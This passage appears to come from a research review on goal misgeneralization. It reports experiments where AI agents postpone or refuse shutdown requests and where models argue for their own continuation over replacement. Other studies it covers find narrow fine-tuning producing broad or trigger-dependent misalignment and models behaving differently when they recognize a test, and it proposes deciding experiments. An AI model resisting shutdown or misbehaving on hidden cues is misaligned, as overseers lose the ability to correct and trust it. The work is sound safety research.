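A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks and models, but its design is too different to count as a replication. The researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through records of AI agents working on programming tasks, then asked a model to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations with developers). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, there were 63,000 trials.

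The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Proposing further task commands also counted as non-compliance. The overall rates were low, at 0.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

In separate runs, the researchers removed the signature check and everything that identified a trusted operator. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read during its task, where the right response is to carry on. These are the Terminal-Bench 2 results:

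| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops caused by 32 hidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 percent | 47.5 percent | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 percent | 6.7 percent | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 percent | 29.1 percent | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 percent | 4.0 percent | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 percent | 7.3 percent | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 percent | 3.7 percent | 12 |
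| Fable 5 | 0.0 percent | 23.0 percent | 1 |

Fable 5 obeyed every request when it could check the signature, but ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests and all but one of the hidden ones. It seems to follow a rule about whose instructions count, since a model whose only goal was to keep running would have no reason to obey a request after confirming it was genuine. Gemini 3.1 Pro may follow a looser rule, since it obeyed most genuine requests and most hidden ones.

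The two sets of runs differed in more than the signature check. The version with the check also included a reminder that the model could verify the request, and it used ten insertion points for each task and wording instead of one. A matched pair would keep the reminder and the insertion points the same and change only whether the signature is valid.

#### The reason given for stopping

A closer comparison changes the wording of the request. One message reported that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, and another reported that the model had used 95 percent of its token budget (its allowance of text). Both told the model to terminate immediately. Without the signature check, the models failed to comply with the overseer in 3.1 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2 and with the budget warning in 31.1 percent. Both messages have the same consequence for the model, so a fixed goal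 of staying in operation does not explain the tenfold difference. Some models apparently treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

On SWE-chat, the request with the highest non-compliance was a polite instruction to stop now and leave the task. Qwen failed to comply with it in 18.2 percent of trials, although it did not mention terminating the model. The lowest rate in all three collections came from a message saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task. A model that cares about its task has little reason to continue after a cancellation, but a model that feared termination would also have had less reason to resist this message, because it didn't mention termination either.

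The request was inserted at different points in the session, which varied the context by degrees. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a session to 1.2 percent near the end, and for DeepSeek from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. Near the end, the models more often claimed that the task was almost done. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 percent near the start to 2.9 percent near the end, largely because it called the request suspicious less often. A constant wish to keep running would not by itself produce opposite trends, but reluctance to abandon nearly finished work and distrust of unexpected messages could.

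Doubt about the sender does not explain every case. In 60.8 percent of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, or a little under 1 percent of all responses, the model had already checked the signature and found it valid. Kimi verified one request and then postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. In other cases the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the options than resistance.

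### The same decision in two roles

These experiments give the model a task that shutdown would interrupt. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models no such task and instead asked them whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model saw the same scores twice, once after being told that it was the system in use and once after being told that it was the proposed replacement.

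The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when assigned that system's role and replacing it when assigned the new one's. The rate was 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. A model that chose at random would score 25 percent, but it would also favor the other system in both roles in 25 percent of scenarios, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this hardly ever happened.

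The two versions form a matched pair, and the role clearly affects the decision. But neither fictional system is the model that answers, so the result does not show that the model has a goal of preserving itself. It may have a constant goal of preserving whatever system the prompt says it is, or it may have learned to argue for whichever side the prompt assigns. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by telling the model it is a salesperson for one of the two systems. The assigned side would stay the same, but the model's own survival would no longer be at stake. If the reversals were just as common, advocacy would be enough to explain them.

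More reasoning reduced the effect. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at its highest. This fits a hasty response to the assigned role better than a settled goal, which more reasoning should help a model pursue. The rate also fell as the replacement's advantage grew, but this does not distinguish between the explanations, because a constant, modest preference for staying would produce the same result.

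### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is a failure in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions, such as violent advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

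In one control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express as well as on the code itself.

They also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the user's message. Even without a planted trigger, models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt asked them to format the answer as Python code. Other models, trained to continue number sequences with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666, gave more misaligned answers as the format of the questions got closer to that of the training data.

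These experiments do not establish that the models have a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and contrast it with goal misgeneralization. The distinction between a fixed fault and a context-dependent rule still applies, but to a general disposition to behave badly rather than to a goal.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing good examples with the bad ones, training on good examples afterward, or using an inoculation prompt, a statement added during training that makes the bad behavior seem requested or acceptable. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods, mainly to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked the models the usual test questions with and without a cue from the training data.

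In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, the rate rose from 0 to 8.7 percent.

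In the experiments with insecure code, the cue was usually a system prompt asking the model to put its answer in a Python string. The table includes a re-test of the control in which users ask for insecure code for a good purpose:

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent insecure code, 80 percent helpful chat | GPT-4o | Python string | Below 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
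| The same | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1 percent | 31.2 percent |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 percent |
| Insecure code requested for a good purpose | GPT-4.1 | Statement of an educational purpose | Near 0 | 7.1 percent |
| The same | GPT-4o | Statement of an educational purpose | Not clearly raised | 0.3 percent |

Asking for a Python string does not make harmful advice more appropriate, so these cues are close to neutral. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment even with the statement of an educational purpose, so the statement alone is not the cause. The evidence for misalignment after 10,000 helpful chats is much weaker. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so the 0.41 percent rate is only about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The re-test also qualifies the original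 control. Stating a good purpose still prevented nearly all misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it left some that the standard questions missed.

When models were trained with inoculation prompts, the cues that triggered the trained behavior were harder to predict. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training prompt, they nearly always did, and they often did even with a prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters. A prompt asking them to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but led others to give the name in up to 90 percent of answers. The rule these models learned seems to depend partly on the prompt's form,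 regardless of its meaning.

Some forms of training weakened the effect. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When it was tested on the general questions with the same prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1 percent after training on another model's answers and reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

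### One disposition or a learned rule

Two accounts fit most of these results. Fine-tuning may give the model a general disposition to behave badly, which the good examples teach it to restrain. A cue may then weaken that restraint. Or the model may learn a conditional rule from the start, such as "behave badly when the topic is fish". On both accounts the model's behavior depends on context, so neither describes a fixed objective in the strict sense. The accounts differ in which other cues should bring the misbehavior back.

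The breadth of the misbehavior is evidence for a single disposition. Once the cue is present, the models give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive users on subjects unrelated to their training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to a small set of directions in its activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. The model may therefore have one bad persona that training can activate, though a learned rule could still determine when that persona appears.

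Other results favor a learned rule. The fish and non-fish recipes were mixed in one round of training, so there was no earlier, general misalignment for later examples to restrain. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that when three families of models were trained only on harmful examples, each with a trigger, misalignment rates still dropped from the usual 9.5 to 23.5 percent. Fine-tuning gave these models no examples of restraint, though their original safety training might have supplied some. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports, from seven experimental setups, that models often learn traits tied to patterns in their training data.

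Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's behavior everywhere and also ties some of the change to particular features, and that the usual remedies mostly remove the general shift. Their examples include a model from an earlier Anthropic study. Safety training on chats eliminated its misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent remained in some tests where it acted as an agent.

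So far, experimenters have tested each model with cues related to its own bad examples. A direct test would be to swap the cues, asking the fish model for Python strings and the insecure-code model about fishing trips. If unfamiliar contexts weaken a general restraint, the swapped cues should also produce misalignment, though perhaps less of it. If each model has learned a specific rule, only its own cue should produce misalignment.

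A second test would put two rules into one model by training it on both poisonous fish recipes and insecure code, diluted with good examples. After checking that fishing questions and requests for Python strings both trigger misalignment, the experimenter would train the model to answer well when asked for Python strings, then test it on fishing questions. A drop in misalignment would suggest that this training had weakened a shared disposition or strengthened a general restraint. If the fishing questions still produced as much misalignment as before, the training had corrected only one rule.

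### Reading motives from logs

Investigators of a real incident often have only a record of what the agents did and wrote. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, inferred a motive from the reasoning and messages of OpenAI's agents. Such records can suggest an explanation that nobody had thought to test. But they describe a single course of events, and the reason a model writes down may not be what caused its behavior.

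In the role-swap experiment, Migliarini and colleagues changed each model's role and kept the scores the same. In the role of the system in use, many models argued against replacement by citing integration costs and operational risks that the prompt never mentioned. In the role of the replacement, they dismissed the same costs. Someone who read only the first set of answers could attribute them to engineering caution, because the contradiction appears only when the two roles are compared.

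The explanations in the shutdown experiment have a similar weakness. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons given for non-compliance, and warn that these labels do not establish the model's motive. On SWE-bench Verified, 52.1 percent of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6 percent called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, and in few of them did the model use the signature check that could have settled the doubt. An experimenter could test whether suspicion was the real cause by showing the model the result of the check without waiting for it to ask. The suspicion was probably genuine if the model then stops, and probably an excuse if it finds a new reason to continue.

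### When the test is itself a cue

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Biyani and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that this happens. This matters for telling a fixed objective from a wrong mapping, because "this is a test" can be the feature that determines which goal the model pursues. A model with a bad disposition might behave well only in tests. A model without one might also look bad in a test if it takes a sudden shutdown notice to be part of a puzzle and keeps working because it thinks the experimenter wants it to.

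To measure how recognizable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. These are the average scores:

| Source of the session | Before the shutdown request | With the shutdown exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

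The request and the model's response to it nearly doubled the score of the real developer conversations. Adding a shutdown request therefore does not isolate one cue, because it can also make the situation look like a test. However, the scores should not be read as literal probabilities. The same judges gave an average of 0.807 to a separate set of transcripts from real use, so the altered SWE-chat sessions looked about as genuine as those. The models under test are also different from the judges and may notice other clues.

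Recognition does not explain the differences between collections in any simple way. The judges found SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 almost equally recognizable, but non-compliance was more than four times as common on Terminal-Bench 2. Within SWE-chat, the recognizability score fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones, while non-compliance stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. If recognition had a large effect there, non-compliance would probably have changed with the score, unless a rise in some models offset a fall in others. Qwen's rate did fall late in the sessions, while Kimi's and DeepSeek's rose.

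Test recognition could also explain some conditional misalignment. A question about gender roles or ruling the world looks like a safety test, but it may look more like ordinary work inside a coding template. A model that hid its misalignment during tests would then appear to have learned a rule about code. This objection applies less to the recipe experiment, because a question about boredom on a fishing trip looks just as much like a test as one about boredom on a road trip.

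An experimenter can vary how much a session looks like a test separately from other cues. Each shutdown request would appear in two versions of the same session, one with realistic file names and user messages and one with the labels of a well-known benchmark. The task, the remaining work and the authority of the request would stay the same. Judges would first confirm that one version looks more like a test than the other. At the rates seen on SWE-chat, detecting a rise in non-compliance from 1.4 to 2.8 percent would take about 1,650 independent responses per version. If non-compliance differs between the versions, the model's choice depends on whether the situation looks like a test. If it doesn't, the experimenter can compare other cues with less concern that the model's recognition of a test is producing the result.

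## Documented failures that still lack a deciding test

Several standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from experiments meant only to show that the failure can happen. Tree Gridworld still needs a test that changes the ground color, and the sphere-visiting agent needs one in which a misleading partner leaves partway through. Monster Gridworld, Keys and Chests, and InstructGPT need more elaborate tests. The experiments proposed below do not come from the papers that reported these failures, and the predicted percentages are only illustrative.

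### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it hits a monster, it loses no reward, and both the shield and the monster disappear. It can carry up to ten shields. Running away doesn't work for long, because each monster has a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn.

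The best policy focuses on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents had little practice without them. In the 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. They still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and the intended rule. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically, picking up shields about as often as a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone.

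A single constant reward produces the intended switch from shields to apples, because a shield is only useful while there are monsters. The switch looks like a context-to-goal mapping, but it is no evidence against a fixed objective. It is still unclear why the 25-step agents switched only partly.

Shah and colleagues describe the wrong goal as collecting both apples and shields, which is a fixed objective. Under the mapping hypothesis, an agent may instead have learned to switch to apples when the monsters are gone, but only in conditions that resemble the first 25 steps. The agent doesn't observe the time step, but a network with memory could track it, and the number of shields the agent carries also partly indicates it. The published curves average eight networks per training length, so they could also reflect a mix of networks that always prefer shields and networks that follow the intended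 rule.

#### Separating monsters from elapsed time

A test could vary the number of monsters and the elapsed time independently. The agent first spends 10 or 60 steps on a board with apples and five monsters but no shields, so it cannot destroy any monsters. The experimenter then rearranges the board so that it has one shield and one apple, each four squares from the agent, and either five monsters or none. Any monsters start equally far from both objects. The agent carries no shields, and the experimenter records which object it reaches first.

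Leaving shields out of the warm-up matters because if the experimenter instead let the agent destroy monsters and kept replacing them, an agent with memory might learn that monsters come back. It would then have a good reason to collect shields on an empty board.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent takes the shield first:

| Explanation | Five monsters, step 10 | Five monsters, step 60 | No monsters, step 10 | No monsters, step 60 |
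|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed objective that also values shields | 90 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Mapping that switches to apples only early in an episode | 90 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Goal mixture | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The deciding result is an interaction, in which the effect of removing the monsters depends on elapsed time. Under the fixed objective, removing them lowers the shield's share by 30 points at both times. Under the mapping, it lowers the share by 80 points at step 10 and by 30 at step 60. Elapsed time can also affect the choice directly, because a shield becomes useful later than an apple does, so an agent that expects the episode to end soon has less use for a shield. If that expectation shifts the choice by the same amount with and without monsters, it produces no interaction.

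The 100-step and 200-step agents are controls. If they don't match the first row of the table, the rearranged board itself is probably confusing them. If a 25-step agent takes the apple nearly every time on boards without monsters, the experimenter should move the shield closer until the choices are about even.

Two extra conditions would rule out other explanations. In the first, a single monster remains and the agent carries five shields, so a sixth would be useless. An agent with the intended goal takes the apple, while one that follows the rule "collect shields whenever a monster is in view" takes the shield. In the second, there are no monsters and the agent carries the maximum of ten shields. An agent that collects shields only because it expects more monsters has no reason to go for an eleventh.

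If the interaction does not appear, the fixed objective is the simpler explanation, but a mapping based on something else, such as the number of apples on the board, is still possible.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing this instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues do not report how often either behavior occurred.

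"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That could be a fixed objective in which keys have value of their own. It could also be a mapping in which the agent pursues whichever is more numerous, keys or chests. Or the agent may have only the intended goal and a mistaken belief that every key will open something, which was true throughout training. Chasing the inventory icons fits all three explanations, because each can lead an agent to approach anything that looks like a key.

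The agent also had little reason to avoid unnecessary keys. Its training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of the remaining chests by only about 2 percent. Collecting a few extra keys is therefore weak evidence that the agent values them. Chasing an inventory icon until the episode ends is stronger evidence, because the agent forgoes every remaining chest.

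#### How a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze what happens when a reward function gives credit for a useful intermediate step. They distinguish the reward r(s) of being in a state from its value V(s), which also counts the rewards that the state leads to. A faulty reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

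r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. Even a small β can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in a common state, moves on to an intermediate state with reward −1, and from there reaches a final state with reward M before returning to the start. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can also choose to remain in the intermediate state.

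Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that keeps looping earns about 0.97 per step on average, while one that stays in the intermediate state loses 1 per step. If a faulty reward gives 5 for the intermediate state, staying there earns 5 per step under that reward, compared with about 1.03 for the loop. The agent then stays there and gets the worst possible true return.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this is likely when rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily return to states that have high value but little reward of their own. They illustrate this with earlier work on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

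The parallel with Keys and Chests is incomplete, because Langosco and colleagues' reward was correct and an agent can collect each key only once. But their training method offers a plausible way for a similar confusion to arise. The critic should raise its estimate of future reward when the agent picks up a key, because each key in the training levels could open a chest. The training signal for the actor combines terms of the form

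δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

for a move from state s to s′. If picking up a key earns no reward but raises the critic's estimate from 4 to 5, δ is about 1, as if the key itself had been worth 1. This credit is accurate as long as chests are plentiful. A frozen actor may keep the resulting attraction to keys in levels where they have no use.

#### Useless keys in familiar and unfamiliar levels

Changing the ratio of keys to chests usually changes how useful a key is, so varying the ratio alone would not decide between the explanations. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the agent six keys at the start and never placing more than six chests in the maze, so that any further key is useless. The maze always contains nine objects, and the mix ranges from six chests and three keys, as in training, to three chests and six keys.

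The agent starts where two dead ends meet, with a key at the end of one and a chest at the end of the other, equally far away. The remaining objects are behind it, so neither choice brings it closer to them. The network has no memory and sees one image at a time, so the experimenter can construct these starting positions without playing through the earlier part of each level.

An agent that values keys for their own sake should go to the key first equally often at every ratio of keys to chests. An agent that pursues whichever object is more numerous should go to the chest first when there are six chests and three keys, and to the key first when there are three chests and six keys. An agent with the intended goal has a slight reason to go to the chest first, but the delay matters so little that it may choose almost at random. Going to the key first is therefore evidence of an attraction to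 keys only if the agent does so well over half the time.

A mistaken belief about keys would also give the same result at every ratio. To distinguish it from a fixed objective, the experimenter can add gray keys that never enter the inventory and open nothing. A frozen network without memory cannot learn this during a test, so gray keys have to appear in some training levels. If the retrained agent can tell the colors apart but still goes out of its way for gray keys, it probably values collecting keys in itself. If it ignores them, the result is less informative, because the agent might value only ordinary keys.

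The experimenter can separately test whether the inventory icons attract the agent by moving them to another corner of the image and leaving the maze unchanged. If the agent's stray path moves to the new corner, the icons are attracting it, and the experimenter should exclude those runs from the comparison between keys and chests.

The rebuilt game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the tests. The training sweep did not vary the ratio of keys to chests in the levels given to a trained network, so it leaves open whether the network learned a fixed wrong goal or a wrong context-to-goal mapping. The game's 15 × 15 grids would be convenient for running that test.

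### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give informative answers because most of its training questions were innocuous. They call this only a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself may have favored such answers.

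*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. First, contractors called labelers wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, the model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation.

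During training, the researchers told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. A labeler following the training priorities might have ranked the advice on stealing above a polite refusal. One of the researchers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, with some labelers preferring them and others not.

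A behavioral test alone cannot classify this failure. A model that learned exactly what a faulty reward taught it could give the same answers as one that learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, about the same amount when it didn't, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. A constant goal of following the user's instructions would explain all three results, but the results don't show whether training had rewarded the harmful answers.

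#### The training records that would settle it

Investigators would need the labelers' rankings for harmful requests, the instructions in force at the time, and the saved reward model. They would also need to know how many such requests occurred in each stage of training, and whether the labelers' own model answers included refusals. These are the main possibilities:

| What the records show | What went wrong |
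|---|---|
| Labelers ranked harmful answers above refusals | The reward was misspecified |
| Labelers preferred refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers higher scores | The reward model generalized badly, and the language model learned from a wrong reward |
| Labelers and the reward model both preferred refusals | The language model misgeneralized, or reinforcement learning was too weak to change its behavior |

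Labelers may also never have compared complying with refusing. If all the answers to a harmful request complied with it, labelers could rank them by how well they were written, but could not indicate whether a refusal would have been better. The reward model would then extrapolate its score for a refusal from other prompts.

The labelers also marked whether each answer gave harmful advice, which would help investigators find the relevant rankings. But most comparisons had only one labeler, and labelers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. If each labeler had a 60 percent chance of preferring a refusal, and the training data contained 20 independent comparisons, there would be about a 13 percent chance that harmful answers won more of them than refusals did. Investigators should therefore count the actual rankings and not rely on the written instructions alone.

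If the rankings are lost, new labelers could compare refusals with harmful answers under the original instructions. This would show which responses labelers tend to prefer under those instructions, but not how the original labelers ranked them. The problem extends beyond InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) finds no stated order of priority among these aims for GPT-4 or follow-up work.

If the records show that the reward favored refusals, a cue intervention can help tell whether the model learned a fixed wrong goal or a wrong context-to-goal mapping. The experimenter would present the same harmful requests in two formats, once as plain questions and once after a few harmless questions with answers. If the model has a fixed goal of being informative, it should give harmful answers equally often in both formats. If it has a wrong mapping that depends on format, it should refuse in one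 and give advice in the other. As a competence check, the experimenter would test whether the model can recognize the harm and decline when a prompt asks it to.

### Practical requirements

The number of trials depends on the smallest effect that the experimenter wants to detect. In the Monster Gridworld design, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of shield choices at step 10 with and without monsters, and p₃ and p₄ the same shares at step 60. The interaction is

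(p₁ − p₂) − (p₃ − p₄)

With n independent trials in each of the four conditions, its standard error is at most 1/√n. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an interaction of 20 percentage points, this gives

n = (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196

or 784 trials for one network. Detecting a 20-point difference between just two conditions would take about 98 trials in each, or 196 altogether. The interaction is four times as expensive because it combines the sampling errors of four shares. The 50-point interaction in the table would need only about 32 trials per condition.

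Each network also needs competence checks with a single object. If an agent reaches a lone apple in all 60 trials, its true failure rate is probably below 5 percent. Running 60 trials each for the shield and the apple in all four conditions adds 480 trials, for a total of 1,264 per network. Eight networks would need about 10,000 short trials. If each trial ends within 20 steps of the rearrangement, all of them together would take less than a million steps. Shah and colleagues trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps.

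More trials cannot make up for having too few networks. If the true interaction varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, then with eight networks and 196 trials per condition, the standard error of the average interaction is about 5.9 points. Ten times as many trials would reduce it only to 5.4, while doubling the number of networks would reduce it to about 4.1. In the color-and-shape mazes, retraining with a different seed could reverse an agent's preference.

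The experimenter should also report each network separately. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained ten networks for each episode length and discarded the best and the worst before averaging. That is reasonable for estimating typical performance, but an experimenter checking whether networks learned different rules should keep all ten.

Finally, before running the test, the experimenter should write down the main comparison, the smallest effect that would count, and how to treat trials in which the agent reaches neither object. Otherwise, almost any network will appear to follow some rule. If an experimenter tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will seem to affect the agent's goal is 64 percent. A feature found this way is worth testing again on new levels, with the direction of the effect stated beforehand.
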